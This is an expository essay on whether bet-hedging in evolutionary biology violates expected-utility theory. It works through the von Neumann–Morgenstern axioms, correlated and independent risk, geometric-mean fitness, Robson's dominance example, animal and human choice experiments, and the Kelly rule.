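# Is bet-hedging expected-utility maximisation over redefined outcomes?

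## Expected utility, bet-hedging and two kinds of risk

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, each option is a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a rational agent chooses the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average of a fixed utility function over outcomes. In evolutionary biology, a lineage is all the individuals that carry the same inherited policy, a rule that each of them follows. A policy is bet-hedging if it lowers the average number of offspring but makes the lineage's growth vary less between generations. The textbook case is desert plants whose seeds do not all sprout in the same year.

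Bet-hedging bears on an old question about whether we should expect evolution to produce creatures that maximise expected utility. In a simple example of the difficulty, a safe option gives 1 offspring and a risky option gives 4 or 1/4 with equal chance, with the same result for everyone who takes it in a given generation. (1/4 means that one parent in four leaves one offspring.) An individual that maximised the expected number of its own offspring would always take the risky option, since 2.125 is more than 1. Yet in the long run, a lineage whose members all do so does not grow, while a lineage that splits evenly between the two options grows by a quarter per generation.

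Whether the evenly split lineage violates expected-utility theory depends on what counts as an outcome. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, traces a disagreement between two economists to this point. Arthur Robson found a violation because he took the outcomes to be numbers of offspring, while Philip Curry found none because he took them to be numbers of offspring relative to the population average. The behaviour also fits the theory if the outcome is the logarithm of the whole lineage's growth.

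### The axioms, and what they leave open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944. They started from an agent's preferences between lotteries and worked out what those preferences must be like for the agent to count as an expected-utility maximiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four axioms, which in plain words are:

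1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third lottery at the same probability leaves the preference unchanged.

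Independence is the contested axiom. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B before a coin toss, and gets its choice on heads but C on tails. The choice makes no difference on tails, so an agent that prefers A to B should still choose A. So an agent that obeys the axiom never strictly prefers a random mixture of A and B to the better of the two. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the axiom in 1952, and experiments since then have found that people systematically violate it.

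What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, where the expected utility of a lottery is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

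The offspring example shows how preferences determine utilities. We can set the utility of 4 offspring at 1 and the utility of 1/4 offspring at 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 1 offspring for sure and a lottery with chance p of 4 and chance 1 − p of 1/4. That p is the utility of 1 offspring. An agent whose p is 1/5 values offspring in proportion to their number, because 1/5 × 4 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 1. An agent whose p is 1/2 is much more cautious. Both maximise expected utility, but their utility functions curve differently, and in this theory an agent's attitude to risk consists entirely of that curvature.

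The theorem assumes a set of outcomes already described and, as Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*, it also assumes their probabilities. The four axioms do not settle how finely to describe the outcomes. Early applications used sums of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent. For an animal that takes the risky option in a good year, the outcome might be "4 offspring", "4 offspring when the average in the population was 2.5", or "a lineage 2.5 times its former size". Each description gives a different set of outcomes and therefore different lotteries, so preferences that violate independence over one set may satisfy it over another. Thoma also notes that the more finely one may divide outcomes, the less the axioms rule out.

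### One coin for each, or one coin for all

Risk is independent when the outcome is drawn separately for each individual, and correlated when one outcome applies to everyone who takes the risk. Economists call the two kinds idiosyncratic and aggregate, and biologists call them demographic and environmental. Okasha explains the difference with coins. With independent risk, each organism has its own coin, and with correlated risk, one coin decides for all of them.

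If all 1,000 members of a lineage choose the risky option, with a separate coin flip for each, about 500 leave 4 offspring apiece and the other 500 leave an average of 1/4, so the next generation numbers about 2,000 + 125 = 2,125. Chance typically shifts that total by only about 60, and by proportionally less in a larger lineage. If one flip decides for everyone, the next generation numbers either 4,000 or 250. Each member has an even chance of 4 or 1/4 in both cases, so it could not tell from its own odds which kind of risk it was running.

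A harsh winter is the standard example of correlated risk, since it can kill a whole population at once. Predation is an independent risk if each animal has a 5% chance of being caught, regardless of what happens to the others. Most real hazards are partly correlated.

Spreading risk is advantageous when it makes a lineage's growth steadier, but making one mother's results steadier need not do that. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, imagine a mother with two eggs and nests that each flood half the time. If she uses one nest, she raises 0 or 2 young with equal chance. If she uses two, she raises 0, 1 or 2, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The average is 1 either way, and her results vary less with two nests. But if the floods are independent, using two nests gains nothing in a large, well-mixed population, because the single-nest mothers who lose both eggs are balanced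 by those who lose neither. If building the second nest reduced the average number of young even slightly, selection would remove the habit.

The geneticist John Gillespie roughly quantified this in 1977. In the approximations that Okasha reports, a type's fitness under purely independent risk is its mean output minus 1/N times the variance, where N is the population size. Under purely correlated risk, it is the mean minus half the variance. In a population of 1,000, the same variance therefore reduces fitness 500 times as much under purely correlated risk as under purely independent risk.

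### Why growth multiplies

Correlated risk is expensive because offspring become parents. Each generation's growth factor, the number by which the lineage's size is multiplied, applies to whatever the previous generations left. *On geometric mean fitness*, a reply to two philosophers who had questioned the measure, sets out the derivation. Write N₀ for the starting size and W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on for the growth factors. After T generations the size is

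N_T = N₀ × W₀ × W₁ × … × W_(T−1).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln N_T = ln N₀ + ln W₀ + ln W₁ + … + ln W_(T−1).

Subtracting ln N₀ and dividing by T leaves the average of the logarithms. If the environment varies independently from one generation to the next, with the same probabilities each time, that average converges to its expected value, E(ln W), by the law of large numbers. The long-run growth rate is therefore exp(E(ln W)), which is the geometric mean of the possible growth factors, or the product of those factors, each raised to the power of its probability.

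If everyone takes the risky option, the rate is 4^½ × (1/4)^½ = 1. A good year and a bad year cancel exactly.

The arithmetic mean of 2.125 is still correct, and after ten generations the expected size of the all-risky lineage is about 1,878 times its starting size. But the median lineage, with five good years and five bad, ends at its starting size. More than half of the expectation comes from a single history, ten good years in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening and leaves the lineage about a million times larger. Over longer periods, the expectation depends on ever rarer histories.

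Payoffs can add up within a lifetime even when growth multiplies across generations, and this can favour the more variable option. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, modelled animals choosing between a constant payoff of 1.8 and a variable one of 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. When each animal makes one choice per lifetime and all face the same conditions, the constant payoff does much better. If an animal makes several such choices before it breeds and adds up the results, good and bad draws partly cancel before growth multiplies across generations. The two strategies do equally well at about five choices, and the variable one does better beyond that.

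### The three growth rates of the example

The choice between 1 offspring for sure and 4 or 1/4 comes from Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. Suppose a share α of the lineage takes the risky option and the rest take the safe one. The growth factor is then 1 + 3α in a good year and 1 − 0.75α in a bad year, so the long-run growth rate is

√((1 + 3α)(1 − 0.75α)) = √(1 + 2.25α − 2.25α²).

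That expression equals 1 both when nobody takes the risk and when everybody does. It peaks at √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25, when half take it. The table also shows independent risk for comparison.

| Policy | Good year | Bad year | Average growth factor | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All take the risky option | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1 |
| Half take each | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.5625 | 1.25 |
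| All take the risky option, one coin each | 2.125 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 2.125 |

In a given year, each individual has 1, 4 or 0.25 offspring on average, and only the lineage as a whole averages 2.5 or 0.625. Its members don't need to coordinate to produce this mix. If each inherits the rule "take the risky option with probability one half" and randomises independently, a large lineage will split almost evenly between the two options.

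If a lineage that always takes the risk and one that splits evenly start at the same size, the risk-taking lineage still has about a 17% chance of being larger after ten generations, but less than a one in a thousand chance after a hundred. The growth rate is therefore a good guide to the eventual outcome but a poorer one to the next few generations, a limitation that *On geometric mean fitness* acknowledges. The derivation also assumes that the population is large and that crowding does not slow its growth. In small populations, the type with the higher geometric mean is not always more likely to take over.

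The tie between the first two rows may be misleading for the same reason. Both lineages have a calculated growth rate of 1. The safe lineage always stays at 1,000. The risky one fluctuates, and its predicted size drops below one individual once bad years outnumber good ones by five, which is bound to happen eventually. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* makes the general point that survival also depends on the variance of the logarithmic growth rate.

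### Caution and diversification

Haaland and colleagues count a safe choice as bet-hedging only if it lowers the individual's expected number of offspring. Some safe choices raise that number. An animal may choose 5 units of food for certain over an even chance of 9 or 1 because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. The cautious forager then has more offspring on average, so an individual that maximised its expected offspring would make the same choice. Only safe choices that lower expected offspring pose any challenge to expected-utility theory.

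A lineage can hedge its bets in two ways. All its members can make the same cautious choice, or it can diversify, with different members doing different things. Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two in an imaginary annual plant for which dry and wet years are equally likely. On a relative scale, a dry-year specialist scores 1 in dry years and 0.58 in wet ones, and a wet-year specialist scores 0.6 and 1. A generalist scores 0.785 every year. It has the lowest average of the three (the specialists average 0.79 and 0.80) but the highest geometric mean, 0.785 against 0.762 and 0.775. A fourth plant, which produces dry-year specialists with probability 0.44 and wet-year specialists otherwise, has an even higher geometric mean of 0.795.

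The generalist and the diversifier get their advantage from different places. In Starrfelt and Kokko's approximation the long-run growth rate is

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ,

where μ is an individual's expected offspring, σ² is the variance of an individual's offspring, and ρ is the correlation between two members of the lineage in the same year. Caution reduces σ². Diversifying reduces ρ, and it can succeed even when σ² goes up, as it does when the diversifier replaces the wet-year specialist. They regard the two as ends of a continuum, and the offspring example bears them out. Moving from all-risky to half-and-half cuts ρ from 1 to about 0.42, but it also cuts σ² from about 3.5 to 2.1, since half the members now face no risk at all. (The formula is built for small fluctuations. It gives 1.28 for the half-and-half policy, close to the true 1.25, but 1.30 for the all-risky policy, whose true rate is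 1.)

Insects with a short breeding season can play it safe by entering diapause, a dormant state, until next year instead of raising a second generation before winter. That second generation may thrive or fail completely, depending on when the season ends. In the model in *Evolution of alternative insect life histories in stochastic seasonal environments*, selection switches sharply towards diapause once season length becomes uncertain enough. Diapause lowers both the average and the variance of fitness. The whole population gives up the second generation where seasons are short on average, but only part of it does where they are longer, so the strategy moves from caution towards diversification.

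Seed dormancy is the best-studied case of diversifying bet-hedging in plants. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* explains that some seeds in a batch stay in the soil even when conditions would let them sprout, so a drought in the growing season cannot destroy them all. In a good year, however, the dormant seeds produce nothing. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* treats the annual plants of that desert as a clear demonstration. In a field comparison, Gremer and Venable found that species whose success after germination fluctuates more keep a larger share of their seeds dormant. Bet-hedging predicts this pattern, but the comparison alone cannot show which trait came first. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation* suggests that a large seed bank could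 instead allow riskier traits to evolve above ground.

Biologists disagree about how to define bet-hedging. Yasui (2022) describes the traditional definition, a trade-off between a genotype's average fitness and the variance of that fitness between generations, and proposes a looser one. Ripa, Olofsson and Jonzén (2009), in *What is bet-hedging, really?*, objected that the traditional definition works poorly in models where fitness depends on how crowded the population is or how common each type is. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with both the traditional definition and Yasui's, and proposes a richer classification of evolutionary responses to unpredictable environments. Some authors apply the term only to randomised policies, which would include the seeds but exclude the insects that all enter diapause.

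## The case that bet-hedging violates expected-utility theory

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, modelled which attitude to risk natural selection favours. If the environment never changes, selection favours the type with the highest expected number of offspring, and that type maximises expected utility. When the environment varies, however, the favoured type does not maximise expected utility. It may even choose a gamble that another available gamble stochastically dominates, meaning that the other gamble is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome and more likely to reach some level.

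The argument takes an outcome to be the individual's own number of offspring. This is the obvious starting point, since the individual makes the choice and its neighbours' broods do not change the size of its own. The individual's utility function can have any shape, but it can depend only on this number.

### What selection maximises

Okasha sets out the criterion that Robson and the biologist John McNamara derived. Each year brings an environment s with probability p(s), independently of other years. Within that environment an individual may also run risks of its own, and r(s) is the average number of offspring over those independent risks. In the long run, the type that takes over is the one with the highest value of

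Σ p(s) log r(s),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. This is the logarithm of the long-run growth rate.

The formula contains two averages with a logarithm between them. The inner average covers independent risk within a year, and the outer average covers correlated risk from year to year.

If all risk is independent, r is the same every year and selection favours the highest r, so an individual whose utility equals its number of offspring makes the choices that selection favours. If all risk is correlated, the inner average makes no difference, and selection favours the choices of an individual whose utility is the logarithm of its number of offspring. Some authors have taken this second result as an evolutionary basis for logarithmic utility. Okasha objects that it holds only for purely correlated risk, which is a special case.

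The two utility functions also rank the same options differently. Suppose an animal can have 4 offspring for certain or an even chance of 9 or 1. Selection favours the gamble if the risk is independent, because a lineage of gamblers then multiplies by 5 each generation. It favours the certain 4 if the risk is correlated, because the gamblers then multiply by only √(9 × 1) = 3 per generation in the long run. On a scale where 1 offspring has utility 0 and 9 have utility 1, the utility of 4 would have to be 0.375 for independent risks and about 0.63 for correlated ones, so an animal that meets both kinds of risk would need both functions.

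Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, express the same gap in terms of consumption. If u(c) is the expected number of offspring from consuming c, selection favours risk aversion equal to the usual measure, −u″(c)/u′(c), when risks are independent. When risks are correlated, it favours risk aversion that is higher by u′(c)/u(c).

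### One lottery with many scores

Okasha's simplest illustration is a lottery that gives 9 offspring or 1, with probability one half each. With a separate coin for each individual, the lottery's score is log 5. With one coin for everybody, the score is ½ log 9 + ½ log 1, which is log 3. Partial correlation gives scores in between. For example, suppose each member of the lineage has a three-quarters chance of 9 offspring in a good year and a one-quarter chance in a bad year. Each member's overall odds are still even, but the lineage grows by a factor of 7 or 3, so the score is log √21, or about log 4.6.

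The individual's expected utility is ½u(9) + ½u(1) in all these cases, whatever u is. So no utility function over own offspring can rank the cases, although they differ greatly in evolutionary success. This problem arises before the independence axiom applies, because the axioms constrain preferences between lotteries, and here the individual's lottery does not determine how well a type that accepts it will do.

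In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) concludes that evolved preferences should depend on how a risk affects others. Individuals should strictly prefer a risk that is independent across individuals to a shared one with the same odds. These preferences are not selfish in the economist's sense, although the derivation counts only copies of a type.

### A worse gamble that wins

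An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the independent and correlated versions of 9-or-1. One could therefore still hope that it breaks the tie the right way. Robson's best-known example removes that hope by making the independent gamble slightly worse:

- In gamble A, everyone leaves 9 offspring with probability one half, and otherwise everyone leaves 1.
- In gamble B, each individual has its own even chance of leaving 8.5 offspring or 1.

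A stochastically dominates B. The chance of at least 8.5 offspring is one half in both, but only A gives any chance of 9. Every expected-utility maximiser that prefers more offspring to fewer must therefore choose A. Yet a lineage that takes A has a long-run growth rate of 3, compared with 4.75 for one that takes B. After ten generations the B lineage is typically about 99 times as large. A lineage that takes B, the independent gamble, would still grow faster if B's better prize were anything above 5.

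The example also violates the independence axiom, because that axiom implies dominance. If an individual prefers 9 offspring to 8.5, independence requires it to prefer an even chance of 9 or 1 to an even chance of 8.5 or 1, since the two gambles differ only in the outcome on heads.

Violating dominance is more serious than violating independence alone. Several alternatives to expected utility, such as John Quiggin's rank-dependent theory, drop independence but keep dominance, so a preference for B is inconsistent with them too. But an individual that chooses A is not mistaken about its own prospects, because its odds really are better. Its type loses because all its relatives have their bad years when it does. Okasha describes this as a case where evolutionary optimality and individual rationality diverge.

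### A mixture that beats both its parts

Suppose the options are 1 offspring for sure and a correlated gamble that yields 4 or 1/4. A lineage whose members each toss their own coin to choose between these options has a growth rate of 1.25, compared with 1 under either pure policy. But an expected-utility maximiser never ranks a mixture of two options above both of them.

Ranking the even mixture above both pure policies would violate independence even if the two were not tied. If the safe option gave 1.05 offspring, always playing safe would beat always taking the risk, 1.05 to 1, and the even mixture would still beat both, at about 1.28.

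Logarithmic utility does not remove the conflict with expected-utility theory, although the risky option carries only correlated risk. An individual with that utility function assigns the same expected utility, 0, to the safe option, the risky one and any mixture of them. The private coin adds an independent risk, which the formula treats differently from the correlated one. If the whole lineage instead followed a single coin toss each generation, its growth rate would stay at 1.

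Robson describes a model by Theodore Bergstrom in which the conflict is even sharper. Squirrels gather nuts in autumn. Those that store enough for a long winter have a 50% chance of surviving the gathering. Those that store only enough for a short winter have a 75% chance, but starve if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, a squirrel that stores little has a 67.5% chance of reaching spring, against 50% for one that stores a lot. The only outcomes are life and death, so the curvature of the utility function cannot matter, and every expected-utility maximiser that prefers to live stores little. A lineage of such squirrels dies out in the first long winter. The best policy for a lineage is to store a lot with probability 0.3, three times the chance of a long winter. This gives a long-run survival rate of about 58% a year, against 50% for a lineage that always stores a lot.

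A mixture can also win without reproduction or correlated risk, and with only two agents. In an example from an online forum, two traders follow the same rule, draw their results independently, and pool the proceeds. They want the highest expected logarithm of the total. A lone trader whose trade multiplies its money by X would maximise E(log X), which is an expected utility. The pair maximises

E(log((X₁ + X₂)/2)),

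where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from the same trade. This quantity depends on pairs of results, so it contains products of two probabilities, whereas expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

One trade leaves the money unchanged and scores 0. A second trade multiplies it by 10²⁰ or by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, with equal chance, and scores about −23.4 because both traders lose almost everything one time in four. If each trader tosses a private coin to choose between the trades, the score is about +5.3, because the double loss happens only one time in sixteen. The mixture therefore ranks above the first trade, which ranks above the second.

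How much risk each trader should take depends on the size of the team. If a bet triples the stake or loses it with equal chance, a lone trader should stake a quarter of its money, but each member of a pair should stake about 46%. As the team grows, the best stake approaches all of a trader's money, and in the limit each trader simply maximises expected money. The traders' departure from expected utility therefore disappears as the team grows, but the lineage's remains at any size because a bad year affects every member.

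### The parallel with Allais

Okasha argues that evolution under risk is closer to the theories that economists developed after Allais than to expected-utility theory. Allais held that a person may prefer $5 to an even chance of $10 for two separate reasons. The second $5 may be worth less to them, or they may dislike the risk itself. Expected-utility theory represents caution only through the curvature of the utility function, and most of its defenders regard Allais's distinction as a confusion. Okasha retells a story in which a professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to an even chance of three copies or none. A utility theorist calls him risk-averse, but the gambler protests that he just has no use for a second copy.

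Evolution has a similar distinction, which can be drawn without looking into anyone's mind. One source of caution is diminishing returns on food, where each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring. The other is the penalty for variance in offspring number in Gillespie's formulas, which applies even when the number of offspring rises in proportion to food. Those formulas have the form that Allais wanted for a rational person's attitude to utilities.

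In the theories that followed Allais, the value of a lottery is often a weighted average of utilities, with weights that may differ from the probabilities. McNamara showed that selection's criterion can take a similar form. The favoured type maximises a weighted average of r(s), where the weight on each environment is proportional to its probability divided by the population's average output in it. In a population that splits evenly between 1 offspring for sure and the correlated 4 or 1/4, the averages are 2.5 in a good year and 0.625 in a bad one, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The risky option is then worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, the same as the safe one, and neither gains on the other. Curry defends an expected-utility reading, which keeps the original probabilities and divides each individual's output by the population average instead.

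The parallel is limited, because the weights in theories such as Quiggin's depend on the individual's own prizes and odds, while McNamara's depend on how everyone else is doing. A theory that values a lottery from its own prizes and odds must give "9 or 1, half each" a single value, whatever weights it uses. The gap between log 5 and log 3 is therefore as much of a problem for that theory as for expected utility. Okasha leaves open whether any particular alternative, such as prospect theory, has an evolutionary foundation.

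### Tests on animals and people

For more direct evidence, Okasha cites laboratory research, described by Kagel, Battalio and Green in *Economic Choice Theory*, in which rats violated the independence axiom in broadly the way people do. In the common-ratio test, a standard test of the axiom, an animal might choose between 3 drops of water for certain and 4 drops with an 80% chance, and then between the same prizes with chances of 25% and 20%. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing, so an agent that obeys independence must choose the same way both times. People often take the certain prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second.

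MacDonald, Kagel and Battalio (1991), in *Animals' Choices Over Uncertain Outcomes*, adapted this test to rats and found clear, systematic violations. Kagel, MacDonald and Battalio (1990), in *Tests of 'Fanning Out' of Indifference Curves*, extended earlier work from gains to losses. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three monkeys thousands of choices over several months. Preferences reversed outright in only 8% of tests, but their strength shifted in 46%. The researchers explain the violations by probability weighting.

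These experiments show that violations of independence do not require language, arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the instructions. Okasha infers that the human and animal patterns may have a common evolutionary origin. But the experiments cannot show that bet-hedging is that origin, because each animal faced its own draws for small amounts of food or drink. Robson's model predicts expected-utility maximisation when risks are independent in this way. Robson listed the Allais paradox in animals among the puzzles that nobody seemed to have addressed in evolutionary terms, and Okasha grants that the specific patterns may have no evolutionary rationale.

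A better test would hold an individual's own odds fixed and change only whether others share the result. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe such an experiment, which Ryan Oprea and Robalino ran on people in 2024. Each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral subject would stack 25 boxes, but subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

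Subjects then repeated the task with their outcomes linked to those of 30 others. In one version, a subject's choice set everyone's stack and a single laser determined everyone's outcome. Subjects took less risk than when they played alone. The difference was statistically significant and about as large as the usual difference between men and women. This caution might only reflect discomfort at gambling with other people's money, so in another version each subject chose only for themselves, after seeing the others' stacks, and the same laser still hit everyone. Subjects were again more cautious. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung the subject's stack from the ceiling, so that its outcomes ran opposite to the others'.

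Conventional expected-utility theory predicts the same choice in every version because the subject's own odds never change. Unlike the rat experiments, the result therefore bears directly on Robson's prediction. But the effect is small, and a group of 31 is much smaller than a lineage. Robson's theory applies to correlation with a very large number of others, so Robson and Robalino have to assume that people carry over a rule of thumb from such settings to small groups.

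### Continuous time and sudden disasters

Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, challenged the idea that correlated risk always calls for extra caution. In Robson's model, each generation reproduces once and dies. Robatto and Szentes instead let births and deaths happen continuously and distinguished two kinds of correlated risk. Environmental variations change the birth and death rates, while natural disasters cut the population all at once. In an interview in Becker (2017), *How We Face Risk*, Robatto gives changes in food and water supply as examples of environmental variations, and earthquakes and floods as examples of natural disasters. He adds that earlier models covered only disasters.

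When the environment varies, the natural outcome is an exponential rate, which is the logarithm of the factor by which a population would grow in a year. A population that quadruples in a year has a rate of log 4, about 1.39, and one that shrinks to a quarter has a rate of −1.39. Rates add up over time, so a population that spends half its time at each rate has an average of zero, the same as a population whose size never changes. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, show that independent risk leads to the same average, provided each newborn gets a fresh draw. Selection then favours the same attitude to both kinds of risk, and a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents that attitude.

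Bet-hedging also loses its advantage over either pure strategy. If half the population takes the risk at every moment, with newborns choosing afresh, the rates halve to about 0.69 and −0.69, which still average zero.

Disasters make correlated risk differ from independent risk again. Suppose each animal has an even chance of surviving a flood. If their fates are independent, every flood halves the population. If instead half the floods kill 90% and the other half kill 10%, each animal's odds are the same, but the long-run survival rate per flood is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30%. Robatto and Szentes find that the favoured behaviour maximises the sum of an expected utility, which covers environmental variations, and a second term for disasters. This second term is not an expected utility, and it makes correlated risk less acceptable than independent risk.

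Robson and Samuelson see no contradiction between the two models. A yearly draw between the factors 4 and 1/4 is the same gamble as one between the rates 1.39 and −1.39. Correlated risk appears harmful when compared with the average factor, 2.125, but neutral when compared with the average rate, zero. They conclude that the apparent effect of the risk depends on how one describes it, and therefore on which riskless alternative one compares it with.

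The yearly growth factor under independent risk does change between the models, from 2.125 in one to 1 in the other. Heller and Robson's work on heritable risk, where offspring start life with their parent's birth rate, suggests why. They find that heritable risk produces faster growth than either independent or correlated risk, because the descendants of lucky parents also reproduce quickly. If every family redraws its rate once a year, with rates of 1.39 and −1.39 equally likely, their formula gives a yearly growth factor of exactly 2.125. So in continuous time, risk that is independent across families produces this growth factor only if offspring keep their parent's rate until the next draw.

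Robson and Samuelson also show that the neutrality depends on assuming that birth and death rates are the same at every age. If animals cannot breed until they reach a certain age, correlated risk to their later fertility makes the population grow more slowly than it would at the average fertility rate. The delay before breeding has the same effect as the gap between generations in Robson's model. But when the environment rarely shifts, correlated risk to fertility speeds up growth if it falls on the young and slows it if it falls on the old.

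Robatto and Szentes argue that a more general neutrality holds for any age structure. Robson and Samuelson attribute this disagreement to different benchmarks. They compare a risky income with its average over environments, while Robatto and Szentes can be read as also averaging over the age distribution that each environment produces. Robson and Samuelson maintain that independent and correlated risks with the same odds still have different effects under either benchmark.

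Which model applies depends on how a species breeds. Robson and Robalino note that if all reproduction happens at a single age, the continuous model gives essentially the same results as Robson's. Desert annuals, the textbook bet-hedgers, come close to that case because they set seed once and die, so their bet-hedging still violates expected-utility theory as long as outcomes are an individual's own offspring. A microbe that divides every few hours while conditions change over weeks is much closer to the case Robatto and Szentes describe.

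## The lineage as the agent: expected log growth

The conflict with expected-utility theory disappears if we define a policy's outcome as the growth factor of the whole lineage. Each policy is then a lottery over growth factors, with one factor for each environment. The evenly split lineage, for example, has an even chance of a growth factor of 2.5 or 0.625. Robson and McNamara's criterion, Σ p(s) log r(s), is the expected logarithm of the growth factor, so it is an expected utility with u = log.

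The criterion is linear in the probabilities of the environments. If good years have probability p, the evenly split lineage scores

p log 2.5 + (1 − p) log 0.625,

which is a straight line in p. Independence follows from this linearity. Suppose one lottery over growth factors scores higher than another, and we mix each with the same third lottery, leaving the original with probability q. The third lottery adds the same amount to both scores, so the gap between them shrinks to q times its former size but never changes sign.

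Robson's two gambles then pose no problem. The shared gamble, A, is an even chance of growing by a factor of 9 or 1, and the independent gamble, B, is a certain growth factor of 4.75. A does not dominate B, because A reaches 4.75 only half the time. Likewise, the independent, partly correlated and fully correlated versions of "9 or 1" are now three different lotteries (5 for certain, 7 or 3, and 9 or 1), so one utility function can rank them.

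### Private coins and shared coins

Individual randomising can beat both pure policies without violating independence, which forbids an agent to rank a mixture of two lotteries above both of them, because it does not produce a mixture of lotteries over growth factors. In a true mixture, one coin toss would settle what the whole lineage did that year. The lineage would then multiply by 1 with probability one half, by 4 with probability one quarter and by 1/4 with probability one quarter. Its expected log growth would be 0, the same as for either pure policy.

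When each member tosses its own coin, the results average out within the year and the growth factor itself changes. In a good year the average growth factor is 2.5, and its log is 0.92, whereas the average of log 4 and log 1 is 0.69. In a bad year the figures are −0.47 and −0.69. Private coins therefore add log 1.25, or about 0.22, in both kinds of year. A lineage that ranks this policy first is choosing a third lottery that is better than the other two.

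Members of a lineage may also act on a cue they all observe. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, gives the example of whether it rains or shines on 1 May, and treats the cue as part of the environment. If rain on that day is unrelated to the season that follows, the cue works like the shared coin and the lineage gains nothing from it.

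### The best share of risk-takers

With a share α of risk-takers, the lineage's score in the running example is ½ log(1 + 3α) + ½ log(1 − 0.75α). Setting the derivative to zero gives

3/(1 + 3α) = 0.75/(1 − 0.75α).

The left side is the proportional gain in a good year from moving a few more members to the risky option, and the right side is the proportional loss in a bad year. Cross-multiplying gives 3 − 2.25α = 0.75 + 2.25α, so α = ½. Both sides then equal 1.2. The gain is larger than the loss when α is below ½ and smaller when α is above it.

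If good years have probability p instead of one half, the same calculation gives α = (5p − 1)/3. Everyone should play safe if p is at most 1/5, and everyone should take the risk if p is at least 4/5.

Heller and Nehama prove that some members of a lineage should take the safe option and others the risky one whenever the safe payoff lies between the risky payoff's arithmetic mean and its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). For a risky payoff of 4 or 1/4, these means are 2.125 and about 0.47. Even if the safe option gave 2 offspring, about 7% of the lineage should still gamble, although this would raise the growth rate only from 2 to about 2.004.

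### Why individual log utility is not enough

Logarithmic utility over its own offspring gives an animal no reason to toss a fair coin, because the animal is indifferent between the safe option, the risky one and any mixture of them. If all members of the lineage choose the same option, the lineage grows by a factor of 1 instead of 1.25.

The problem remains when small changes in the payoffs break the tie. If the safe option gives 1.05 offspring, every log-utility individual takes it, and if it gives 0.95, none does. But the best share of risk-takers only changes from about 48% to about 52%.

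The lineage's score averages offspring over members and then takes the logarithm, whereas the individual's utility takes the logarithm before averaging and so does not count one member's four offspring as making up for another's failure. The individual also cannot obtain the lineage's lottery for itself, since no option available to it yields 2.5 or 0.625. Heller and Nehama note that individual log utility is the best that selection can do only if all members must have the same preference and choose without randomising.

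### The Kelly rule and ergodicity economics

The same mathematics applies to a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Under the rule that John Kelly proposed in 1956, the gambler stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, set out the correspondence with biology. The gambler's bankroll is the lineage, the horses in a race are the possible environments, and the share staked on each horse is the share of offspring suited to that environment. If only the matching offspring survive, the score is

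Σ pᵢ log(fᵢoᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of environment i, fᵢ is the share bet on it, and oᵢ is the payout. Since log(fᵢoᵢ) = log fᵢ + log oᵢ, the payouts make no difference to the best choice, which is to set each share equal to the probability. This proportional rule fails when mismatched offspring also leave descendants. In the running example, a 60% chance of a good year calls for two thirds of the lineage to take the risk.

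A research programme called ergodicity economics, associated with the physicist Ole Peters, extends Kelly's idea. On this approach, people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time instead of their average wealth across possible outcomes. This leads to logarithmic utility when gains multiply and linear utility when they add up. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledges that the logarithmic case is mathematically equivalent to the utility function that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century. Bernoulli, however, argued from how people value money, not from growth over time.

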